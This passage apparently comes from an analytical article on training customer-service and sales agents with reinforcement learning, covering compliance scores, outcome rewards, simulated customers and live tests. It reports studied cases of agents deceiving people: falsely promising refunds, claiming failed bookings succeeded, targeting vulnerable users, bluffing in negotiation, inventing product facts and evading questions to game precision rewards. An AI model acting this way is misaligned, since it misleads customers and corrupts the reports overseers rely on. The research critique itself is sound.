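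LongCat-Flash gave vouchers to 93% of customers but scored only a little over 2 for satisfaction. Vouchers alone evidently did little for these simulated customers, some of whom would accept only a refund. This may be why the trained agents could give fewer vouchers while raising satisfaction. Real customers might respond more strongly to compensation, which would make it harder to stay within the budget.

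All the satisfaction scores come from a simulator. Gao and colleagues used one model to play the customers in training (Qwen2.5-32B) and another in testing (DeepSeek-V3.2), so the agent hadn't simply learned to please one model. They also tested the agents on τ²-bench, a benchmark of service tasks in other industries. In its retail and airline tasks, a program checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state. The larger InteractCS-RL agent completed 28.0% of the airline tasks, compared with 20.0% for the SFT model, and 47.4% of the retail tasks, compared with 43.9%. Neither test involved real customers. The work appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, and Gao and colleagues have released their code and data, so others could run a test with real customers.

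### A refund promise that cost nothing

A limit on vouchers does not stop an agent from making other unauthorized promises, as one conversation printed by Gao and colleagues shows. A customer complains that a meal was terrible, refuses to send photos and insists on a refund. The agent correctly withholds the voucher for lack of evidence, but then tells the customer that it "will initiate the refund process immediately", which it has no power to do.

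The paper presents this conversation as an example of principled adherence to the SOP, and the judge gave it 12 out of 12 for logic, even though a refund promise should lose a point under the judge's own criteria. The conversation also counts as costing nothing in the budget because the agent didn't issue a voucher. An agent could therefore keep its voucher rate at zero by promising every customer a refund.

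The company had already taken the strongest available precaution against unauthorised refunds by giving the agent no way to pay them. The agent could still falsely promise one. Rules about actions are much easier to enforce than rules about words, because a program can block a second voucher or a payment above a limit. Enforcing rules about words requires a way to recognise breaches, such as REPO's list of forbidden terms or a judge.

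Even for actions, passing a test does not show that an agent will never break a rule. A program checked whether the agents used the correct output format and obeyed fixed rules such as the limit of one voucher per conversation. Both InteractCS-RL agents passed in all 240 conversations with each customer group. With no failures in 240 conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.2%.

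### An early compliance score

Researchers were training models to recognise compliance before the current generation of service agents. Min, Sodhi and Ramakrishnan (2023) built one called ComplianceScorer, described in *Workflow-Guided Response Generation for Task-Oriented Dialogue*. They cut recorded support conversations into blocks, each leading up to one step of the company's workflow, and trained the scorer to rate the block that belonged to a given step higher than a block from a different step. The scorer therefore learned to recognise what a block was about, and only indirectly whether the agent had carried out the step correctly.

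Min and colleagues used this score to train a small language model that talked to a simulated customer. When they told the model the correct next step, reinforcement learning raised its compliance score from 0.79 to 0.87, the same score as human agents' replies. When the model had to predict the next step itself, the score stayed at about 0.67. In a separate check, three people judged 100 outputs from each source.

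| Source of replies | ComplianceScorer | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Model after reinforcement learning | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Human agents | 0.63 | 0.46 |

The scorer rated the trained model slightly above human agents, but the annotators rated it well below them. The annotators' rating also rose with training, so compliance probably improved somewhat, though a difference of that size could be chance in a sample of 100. The scorer's rank correlation with the annotators was between 0.16 and 0.41, depending on the source of the replies. The model also used a narrower range of phrases after training, although this didn't happen on a second dataset.

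This model was very small by current standards, and today's LLM judges can be given the rules that ComplianceScorer never received. But a judge given the rules can still miss an obvious violation, as the perfect score for the refund promise shows.

### Deducting points for skipped steps

A program can check compliance with some procedures without judging any text. The banking agent in *RL-ADA* must look up the customer's account, which counts as verifying identity, before it uses another tool, such as the one for disputing a charge. The agent loses 1.2 points for skipping this check and 1.8 for failing to call the tool that the case requires. According to the paper, the reward is then negative "regardless of other scores".

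The listed rewards don't support this claim. An agent that skips the identity check can still earn 0.5 for correctly formatted output, 1 for choosing the right tool and up to 2 from the judge, for a total of at most 2.3 points after the deduction.

Even a negative total reward wouldn't guarantee that the model learns to run the check. If all 16 attempts in a GRPO group skip it, each loses 1.2 points, and the deduction cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average.

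The agent trained against a second model that played difficult customers. Afterwards, it checked the account first in 83% of test scenarios, up from 58%. It fully passed 50% of the scenarios, up from 25%, but the share it failed stayed at 33%. Its failures had come from choosing the wrong tool, but after training it always chose the right one and failed on procedure or conversation quality. There were only 12 test scenarios, so the improvement in account checks comes from about three of them. The researchers didn't train a version without the deductions, so the difficult customers or another part of the reward may have caused the improvement.

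*RL-ADA* recommends a separate test before release for scenarios that the company considers non-negotiable, such as fraud and identity verification. The agent would have to succeed in, for example, at least 90% of them. Good results elsewhere then couldn't hide failures in these scenarios. But with a 90% threshold, an agent that mishandled one fraud case in ten would still pass.

### Rewarding only what the agent can support

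*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained to answer questions about a bank's referral bonuses. The agent's tools can only read information, so the main risk is that it says something wrong or forbidden. Imitating human operators would have added to that risk, because about a quarter of the 8,680 factual claims the researchers checked in operators' replies lacked full support in the documents and records available to the agent.

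They therefore rewarded individual claims. Precision, $p$, measures how well the evidence that the agent retrieved supports the claims in its answer. Coverage, $c$, measures how many of the operator's verified claims the answer includes. One reward combines them as

$$F_1 = \frac{2pc}{p + c},$$

which is high only when both are high. Stoianov and colleagues compared different rewards on 500 conversations that an older bot had failed to handle. Hallucinations in this table include breaches of the company's rules for replies.

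| Reward | Text answers with hallucinations | Outcomes that met the customer's need | Cases answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Precision alone | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Coverage alone | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| $F_1$ of both | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |

Rewarding precision alone led to the fewest hallucinations, but it also produced fewer text answers than the other two rewards and met the customer's need least often. An agent can avoid unsupported claims by giving a very short reply, ignoring part of the question or passing the customer to a person. The trained agent still answered in text more often than the untrained model, so much of the evasion must have consisted of leaving information out of those answers.

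Precision is a compliance score for the rule that an agent should state only what it can support. An answer whose only claim is supported scores 1, while an answer with nine supported claims and one unsupported claim scores about 0.9, even if it is far more useful. A compliance score is therefore also a proxy, and an agent can raise it by doing less of its job. Similarly, an agent could obey a ban on false promises perfectly by never offering anything.

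Precision also ignores rules about what the agent may reveal. The bank's records can show the bonus of the person who sent an invitation. Telling the invited customer that amount is accurate and fully supported, but the rules forbid it. Stoianov and colleagues added a "rulebook gate" for such cases, which multiplies the reward by

$$0.4 + 0.6g,$$

where $g$ is a judge's score for compliance with the rules in the agent's instructions. With the gate, hallucinations fell from 26.7% to 17.2% of text answers, and the share of cases answered in text rose from 70.0% to 79.8%. The share of outcomes that met the customer's need hardly changed. So the gate didn't make the agent more evasive, even though a reply that broke every rule would still keep 40% of its reward.

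Specific checks worked better than the judge's overall compliance score. Professional assessors reviewed 674 of the agent's answers, and the researchers turned their complaints into 14 yes-or-no checks, then kept ten and gave each a weight from 0.1 to 0.5. With a reward that already put more emphasis on precision, replacing the gate with these checks lowered hallucinations from 12.3% to 8.1%. The share of cases with text answers rose from 78.2% to 89.3%, and the share with outcomes that met the customer's need rose from 60.5% to 70.5%. The new reward also penalised replies that missed the customer's request, which probably explains part of the last improvement.

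These checks are still penalties that other scores can outweigh. A forbidden disclosure has the highest weight, 0.5, and removes 30% of the reward. The researchers also kept a check only if the agent failed it in more than 5% of conversations and clearly more often than human operators did. This is a reasonable way to find common faults, but it would exclude a check for a rare, serious breach.

### How the agent did with real customers

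Stoianov and colleagues tested several agents on live traffic for nine days, with about 3,800 customers each. One was trained with a reward for matching templates of good operator replies. On a separate set of conversations, a judge preferred its answers to the final agent's in 74.2% of decided comparisons. With real customers, however, it closed 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 84.4% for the final agent. The two agents' rewards also differed in other ways, so the templates may not fully explain the result. Still, this is a rare direct case in which a conversation-quality score ranked two trained agents in the opposite order from a business measure.

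A larger eight-day test compared the final agent with the bank's existing bot, which followed a fixed decision tree. The agent closed 80.8% of conversations without an operator, compared with 63.3% for the old bot. A conversation can close without solving the customer's problem, but fewer of the agent's customers came back within 48 hours (28.9% against 34.1%), which suggests that they weren't just giving up. Assessors found at least one error in 9.3% of the agent's reviewed conversations and 25.9% of the old bot's. The test compared two complete systems, so it can't show how much the reward contributed.

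The company had set an acceptance limit of 5% for critical errors, and assessors found them in 0.7% of 722 reviewed segments. But this limit too applies to an average, so meeting it does not rule out critical errors in individual segments.

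## Does tying the reward to the outcome solve the problem?

An outcome-tied reward depends on the result of a conversation, such as a completed payment, rather than on how the replies sound. A warmer apology does not increase the reward unless it helps settle the case. The developer also no longer has to guess which qualities of a reply lead to results. The quality score on the matchmaking platform relied on such a guess and included contextual memory, which had almost no relationship with payment.

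The case for tying the reward to the outcome is strongest when a program can check the result. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated 20,000 service tasks for imaginary companies, each with a working database. An agent succeeds only if the database ends in exactly the right state, for example with the correct flight booked, so persuasive language alone earns no reward. Training uses GRPO on the final result and adds a penalty for any step that moves the database further from the right state. The database rejects entries that break the company's rules, and each rejected attempt is also penalized.

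On the service benchmark τ²-bench, reinforcement learning with this reward raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate from 62.7% to 79.5%. However, a version trained only to imitate the full set of verified conversations reached 77.5%, so most of the improvement did not require reinforcement learning. With an 8-billion-parameter model, imitation did slightly better than reinforcement learning, at 72.1% against 71.8%.

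Most business results are harder to check than a database entry. Even when the company records a sale correctly, the agent may have lied to get it. During training, the customer is usually a language model, which may "buy" for reasons that wouldn't persuade a person.

### A sale, a closed ticket and a satisfied customer

Sales, closed tickets and satisfaction ratings are different targets, although companies often treat them as interchangeable signs of success. A sale means the customer paid, perhaps for something unsuitable. A ticket can close because the agent solved the problem or because the customer gave up. A satisfaction rating reflects what the customer believes when giving it.

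Suppose a customer asks to cancel a subscription. The table compares three invented ways for the agent to handle the call.

| What the agent does | Subscription kept | Ticket closed | Rating after the call | Customer's wish met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels the subscription | No | Yes | High | Yes |
| Offers a cheaper plan, which the customer gladly accepts | Yes | Yes | High | Yes |
| Says it has cancelled, but leaves the subscription running | Yes | Yes | High | No |

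If the reward is for keeping subscriptions, closing tickets and earning good ratings, an agent can earn it either by offering the cheaper plan or by lying, because the customer doesn't discover the lie until the next bill arrives. A company could wait two months and count only customers who hadn't complained, but the delay makes credit assignment harder. The bank in the study by Stoianov and colleagues used a much shorter version of this check, counting customers who came back within 48 hours.

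The company's outcome can conflict with the customer's interest even when nobody lies. Customers who no longer want a service are best off cancelling, but an agent rewarded for keeping subscriptions does worst when they cancel. A loan agent earns the same reward whether or not the borrower can afford the repayments. In InteractCS-RL, a voucher counts as a cost even if the customer deserves it. If the company wants only the sale, an agent that pressures people into buying has learned what the company wanted. This fails the customer, but it is a proxy-reward failure only if the company also wanted customers to be treated fairly.

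### Deception that nobody programmed

In an early example, *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained agents to negotiate with a partner over how to divide books, hats and balls. Each side had private values for the items, totaling 10 points, and scored the value of what it received, or zero if the two failed to agree. Some agents feigned interest in items that were worthless to them so they could later "concede" them for something valuable. The people whose negotiations the agents had first imitated were generally honest, but the reward counted only points, and bluffing was one way to win them.

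Williams, Carroll and colleagues found deception in a setting closer to customer service in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one test, the agent tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the agent admitted the error. After training, the agent often claimed that the booking had succeeded, tried to talk the user out of the trip, or carried on as if it had never tried to book.

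In another test, a chatbot gave advice on personal problems, and only 2% of users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while it treated the others properly. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity hardly changed, so they didn't reveal the problem either.

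The remedies worked only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data stopped the booking agent from lying about successful bookings, but the agent then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. All the users were simulated, the conversations were only one or two turns long, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. Still, the booking result requires only that customers can't see an error and give a rating before they find out, and both conditions are common in customer service.

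*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a later paper on developing chat characters, reports related problems in a live product. The developers built models to predict whether users would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up. These predictions agreed well with the developers' preference reward model in comparisons of finished versions, but were unsuitable as direct rewards. Users often gave no rating to a clarifying question and then rated the final answer, so the thumbs-up predictor favoured long answers over questions. A service agent trained this way might avoid asking for an order number. Ratings also clustered around thanks and goodbyes, much like the "love" reactions in the earlier study of user feedback. After a failed training experiment, the developers used these predictions only to help rank candidate replies.

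The model may also be unable to tell which users are easy to please. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) trains models to satisfy a mixed population of users and examines whether they become more willing to side with everyone or worse at distinguishing users who are at fault from those who aren't. Earlier theory predicts that when user types are hidden, preference training optimises for an average over them. A service agent might then become too agreeable with all customers, instead of singling out the vulnerable ones as the models did in the study by Williams and colleagues.

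### More persuasive and less accurate sales pitches

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training for sales makes a model misrepresent products. Two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, wrote pitches for electronics from real Amazon product descriptions. Twenty simulated customers each chose between two pitches for the same product. One method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate the pitch most customers chose. A second method, text feedback, added training to predict the customers' comments. Neither method is PPO or GRPO, but both learn from customers' choices.

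The sales gain below is how far the trained model's win rate in direct comparisons with the original exceeded 50%, in percentage points. Misrepresentation is the share of pitches that GPT-4o judged misleading about the product.

| Model and method | Sales gain | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57.1% |
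| Qwen, text feedback | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% | 39.6% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |

In one example, the original model's pitch for a Garmin watch case made no claim about the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described the case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

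The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. Sales were also measured as choices between two pitches, with no option to buy nothing.

The 14.0% rise amounts to only about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and El and Zou averaged the results. In two checks, the rate was 2.54% both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the third. Qwen's misrepresentation rose more, but its sales hardly improved, so its false claims apparently won few extra customers.

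El and Zou found better evidence when they repeated the experiment with simulated customers defined by traits such as age and income instead of short biographies. Misrepresentation rose in all eight combinations of model, method and audience. The largest absolute increase, from 2.44% to 3.58%, is about 12 more pitches in 1,024. The eight results aren't independent, because methods that share a model and audience also share a baseline, but their consistent direction suggests a small real effect.

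Real people also favored the model trained on text feedback over the original Llama model, saying in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%) that its pitch would make them more likely to buy. This supports the gain in persuasiveness but doesn't show that false claims caused it, because El and Zou didn't compare accurate and inaccurate pitches separately.

These results fit the earlier explanation of omission, because the reward counted sales but not accuracy, just as the earlier reward counted fluency but not compliance. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't reject one for contradicting the product description. A real buyer might return the watch case, but the training reward would already have counted the sale. Instructing the models to stay truthful didn't prevent the increase. A separate reward for accuracy would address the omission more directly. The bank's agent supports this,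 since checks on its claims reduced hallucinations.

### The gap between one customer and another

A simulated customer can also teach an agent tactics that work less well on people. In 2017, Lewis and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a negotiation agent that reached a deal with its training partner 89.9% of the time, but with people only 67.3% of the time. Its average score, counting failed negotiations as zero, was 7.1 with the partner and 4.3 with people. The model trained only to imitate human negotiators averaged 4.7 with people, so reinforcement learning had made the agent slightly worse at negotiating with them.

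Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, define this gap as

$$\Delta = J_{\mathrm{train}} - J_{\mathrm{deploy}},$$

where $J_{\mathrm{train}}$ is the agent's average reward with its training partner and $J_{\mathrm{deploy}}$ is its average reward with the partners it meets later. They prove that

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Cov}\bigl(R,\; 1 - \bar w\bigr),$$

where the covariance is over conversations with the training partner and $R$ is the reward for a conversation. $\bar w$ measures how likely that conversation would be with the new partners, relative to the training partner. The gap is positive when the conversations that earn the most are ones that new partners would seldom go along with.

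Wang and colleagues at ByteDance and its car platform Dcar measured the gap on the same negotiation game that Lewis and colleagues used. They trained some agents against a fixed partner, then tested them with two large general-purpose models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their own method, IB-RL, trains two negotiators together, so the table gives agreement rates for both.

| Negotiator | With training partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With a copy of itself |
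|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, fixed partner Qwen-3.5-4B | 86.5% | 43.1% | 52.3% | 17.9% |
| 4B, fixed partner DeepSeek | 56.7% | 40.6% | 56.7% | 37.3% |
| 4B, IB-RL | 51.7% | 65.7%, 58.9% | 72.3%, 64.9% | 64.4%, 62.8% |
| 9B, fixed partner Qwen-3.5-9B | 89.7% | 79.4% | 59.6% | 56.3% |
| 9B, fixed partner DeepSeek | 86.4% | 88.4% | 86.4% | 46.2% |
| 9B, IB-RL | 97.4% | 94.8%, 92.9% | 98.4%, 92.7% | 71.9%, 70.6% |

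The negotiator's agreement rate fell from 86.5% with its training partner to 43.1% with GLM-5.2 and 52.3% with DeepSeek, but its expected reward changed much less. A negotiator earns the value of the items it receives, so its expected reward is roughly the agreement rate times the average value of a deal. The 4-billion-parameter negotiator's deals gave it 26% of the total value with its training partner, 41% with GLM-5.2 and 46% with DeepSeek. Its expected reward was therefore 0.23 with the training partner, 0.18 with GLM-5.2 and 0.24 with DeepSeek. By the paper's own definition, the gap was about 0.02.

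The larger negotiator trained against Qwen saw its expected reward fall sharply, from 0.68 with Qwen to 0.29 and 0.19 with the new partners. When the same model was trained against DeepSeek, its reward barely fell with GLM-5.2 (0.53 against 0.52), so a capable training partner can greatly reduce the drop.

The paper also treats an agent's poor results with a copy of itself as evidence of the gap. This test is harsh for an agent that will sell to people, because two copies that both hold out for a good deal may never agree.

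### Training both sides together

One way to stop an agent from exploiting a fixed partner is to let the partner learn too. Lewis and colleagues tried this, but the agents' messages drifted away from human language, so the researchers kept the partner fixed. They also alternated reinforcement learning with further imitation of human conversations.

IB-RL trains two separate models in the same conversations, each with its own reward. Each model's results are compared only with those of its own other attempts, and each update changes only the probabilities of the words that model wrote. In sales training, the seller's reward depends mainly on the result of the call, while the customer's depends on how realistically it behaves, so the customer has no direct incentive to agree or refuse.

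Wang and colleagues use several measures, besides the usual KL penalty, to keep this process stable. In 30% of cases, one of the two models is paired with an older version of the other, so it can't rely on its partner's latest habits. The customer model also learns more slowly than the seller, with half as many updates and a tenth of the learning rate. Without the older partners and the slower schedule, the seller's reward collapsed after about 25 rounds of training and its replies became repetitive templates. These measures make the problem that Lewis and colleagues met more manageable but don't eliminate it.

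In negotiation, IB-RL's 9-billion-parameter agents reached agreement with GLM-5.2 more often (94.8% and 92.9%) than the best agent trained against a fixed partner did (88.4%). Their expected rewards were also higher, at 0.56 and 0.63 against 0.52, so they didn't reach more agreements simply by conceding everything. However, one of them had a much higher reward with its training partner (0.79) than with the new partners (0.60 on average). Training agents together can therefore also create habits that work only within the pair.

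### More successful calls and more false claims

Wang and colleagues also applied IB-RL to outbound calls about buying cars. A call succeeds if the customer adds the company as a contact on the messaging service WeChat. This is a useful step towards a sale but involves no payment.

In the tests, GPT-5.5 played 500 customers, and each agent called every customer three times. The paper's main measure is the share of customers with at least one successful call out of three. The paper also reports the shares with at least two and with all three. The average of these three shares is the success rate per call, which is much lower than the main measure. The paper's statistical comparisons match the per-call rates.

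| Agent | At least one success in three calls | Success per call | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, SFT | 4.8% | 1.6% | 10.3% |
| 4B, fixed SFT customer | 37.2% | 15.1% | 9.7% |
| 4B, fixed DeepSeek customer | 22.4% | 9.1% | 25.5% |
| 4B, IB-RL | 53.4% | 22.9% | 28.6% |
| 9B, SFT | 62.8% | 29.9% | 2.5% |
| 9B, fixed SFT customer | 78.8% | 42.9% | 13.5% |
| 9B, fixed DeepSeek customer | 84.6% | 52.9% | 9.9% |
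| 9B, IB-RL | 89.6% | 58.9% | 8.5% |
| GLM-5.2, without sales training | 85.4% | 54.0% | 3.8% |

IB-RL had the highest success rate at both agent sizes, but its hallucination rate was nearly three times that of SFT for the smaller agent and more than three times for the larger one. Under the printed audit instructions, each call gets a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent made false claims. If the hallucination rate is the share of calls with a yes verdict, the smaller agent made false claims in more calls (28.6%) than it succeeded in (22.9%).

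Training both sides isn't the main cause of the hallucination, at least in the larger model, because the versions trained against one fixed customer hallucinated more than IB-RL. Selling also doesn't require false claims. The small agent trained against a fixed SFT customer raised its success rate per call from 1.6% to 15.1% without hallucinating more, and GLM-5.2 sold well while making few false claims. Wang and colleagues describe a reward that combines per-turn scores with the result of the call and has no separate penalty for inventing facts.

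The true rate of false claims may be even higher, because under the audit instructions a claim counts as false only if it contradicts a recorded fact about the car, such as its price or mileage. Invented details that the records don't cover aren't counted, and neither is ordinary sales exaggeration.

The rules for the simulated customer may also have helped agents that made false claims in the tests. The customer's willingness rises by 0.08 when the agent offers concrete content or evidence, but by only 0.01 when the agent admits uncertainty and offers to check. The customer's instructions leave factual contradictions to the later audit, so an invented mileage figure could help as much as a true one. These rules applied only in the tests, so they can't explain why the agents learned to invent facts, but they may have inflated the success of agents that did.

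Giving the seller and customer separate rewards proved important. When they shared one, the larger agent's main success measure fell from 89.6% to 38.0%, and its hallucination rate rose to 23.9%. The two models had learned to raise their shared reward in ways that did not make calls succeed with other customers.

Two people also read 200 test conversations without knowing which agent had taken part. Each person's judgment matched the recorded result in 92% of cases. This confirms that a recorded success usually meant the simulated customer had agreed, but whether a real person would have agreed remains untested.

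### A correct result with a predictable customer

A reliable check of the result doesn't stop an agent from exploiting its simulated customer. Zeng and colleagues demonstrated this with their database tasks. They trained two agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. They set the customer's temperature, which controls how much its wording varies, to 0.1 for one agent and 1.0 for the other.

The agent trained with the more predictable customer earned higher rewards and learned faster. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, this agent's success on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, while its results with DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed high throughout. The agent trained with the more varied customer earned less reward in training, but its results with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the other agent's.

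The reward was correct in every case, since the database ended in the right state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints from its predictable customer. If a customer answered differently and didn't give those hints, the agent would fail at tasks it had seemed to master. This is over-optimisation against a customer instead of a score, and it can't be detected from the agent's training reward.

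Variety doesn't reliably solve the problem, though. Wang and colleagues trained one of their larger sales agents against three different customer models in turn, and it succeeded in only 31.5% of calls. Agents trained against a single fixed customer succeeded in 42.9% and 52.9%. The researchers suspect that what the agent learned from one customer interfered with what it learned from the others. Varied wording from one customer may have a different effect from a mix of different customers, but neither study compared the two directly.

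### Making simulated customers more realistic

Another approach is to calibrate the simulator, which means training it to respond more like real users. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes two common faults of uncalibrated simulators: they accept wrong answers too readily, and they give away information the agent should have to ask for. In customer service, such a simulator might accept any promise that a refund is on its way.

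They also prove a limit on how misleading a simulator can be. Let $\delta_i$ measure how much its responses differ from real users' responses at turn $i$. For a conversation of $H$ turns in which no single reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size,

$$|J_{\mathrm{real}} - J_{\mathrm{sim}}| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i.$$

The factor $H - i$ appears because a wrong response early in the conversation can affect every later reward. If $\delta_i$ is 0.02 at every turn, the limit is $1.1\,R_{\max}$ for ten turns and $4.2\,R_{\max}$ for twenty. The paper concludes that simulator errors compound quadratically.

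That conclusion is too pessimistic for an agent that earns a single reward at the end. Each error can then affect only one reward, so the same reasoning gives a limit of $R_{\max}\sum_i \delta_i$, or $0.2\,R_{\max}$ for ten turns and $0.4\,R_{\max}$ for twenty. This applies to agents rewarded only for a sale and to the paper's experiments, which reward only the final result.

In those experiments, a model with 4 billion parameters helped simulated users edit documents and solve mathematics problems. One version trained by replying to recorded conversations, and two others trained by holding whole conversations with a simulator.

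| Training | Document editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Recorded conversations | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Uncalibrated simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

In editing, training with the uncalibrated simulator made the model worse than it was before training, while training with the calibrated simulator made it slightly better. The mathematics results are weaker evidence, because the advantage of calibration was smaller than the variation between repeated runs with the uncalibrated simulator.

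The paper presents calibration as a way to match human behaviour, but the conversations used for it came from a much larger language model playing the user. The experiments therefore show that imitating a better simulator can help. They don't show how much closer calibration brings the simulator to real people.

Calibrating the simulator on real conversations, as DuCA's developers did, avoids this problem, but the recorded customers were responding to human staff or to an older system. As training leads the agent to say things that nobody said in those recordings, the simulator has to extrapolate customers' reactions, and its predictions are least reliable where the agent has changed most.

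### What a live randomised test can establish

A live randomised test assigns real customers to different agents at random. The groups are then alike on average, so if one agent brings in clearly more payments in a large test, the agent caused the difference. This conclusion doesn't depend on a model of how customers behave. A simulator can show which agent does better only if real customers respond as the simulated ones do.

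In a live test, a company can also track returns, complaints and cancellations after the conversation ends, which would eventually expose the agent that lied about cancelling a subscription. Including a group that receives no call, as ByteDance did when it tested its loan agent, shows how many people would have bought anyway.

The outcome alone doesn't show how the agent achieved it. A booking agent that hides errors could win a live test of same-day satisfaction, so someone also has to check what it told customers. A live test also doesn't show that the reward made the difference if the agents differ in other ways. For example, REPO's live test compared a new language model with an older system of a completely different design.

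Live tests need many conversations when the outcome is rare. At the matchmaking platform's conversion rate of 0.5%, a test would need about 330,000 conversations per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative improvement. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% with the same probability would take about 1,100 conversations per agent. Simulators are still useful for rejecting bad agents without a large live test, and for testing dangerous situations such as fraud before any customer is exposed to them.

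*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a live test that compared sources of reward for a video recommendation system. Training on a reward model's scores raised watch time by 0.537% and the number of videos viewed by 0.505%. Training on real users' reactions raised them by 0.610% and 0.647%. These differences are small, and the report gives no margins of error. A hybrid of the two rewards matched real reactions on views but raised watch time by only 0.118%, less than either reward alone. Recommending a video is much simpler than holding a sales conversation, and watch time has the same weakness as a sale, because people can spend longer on an app without being glad they did.
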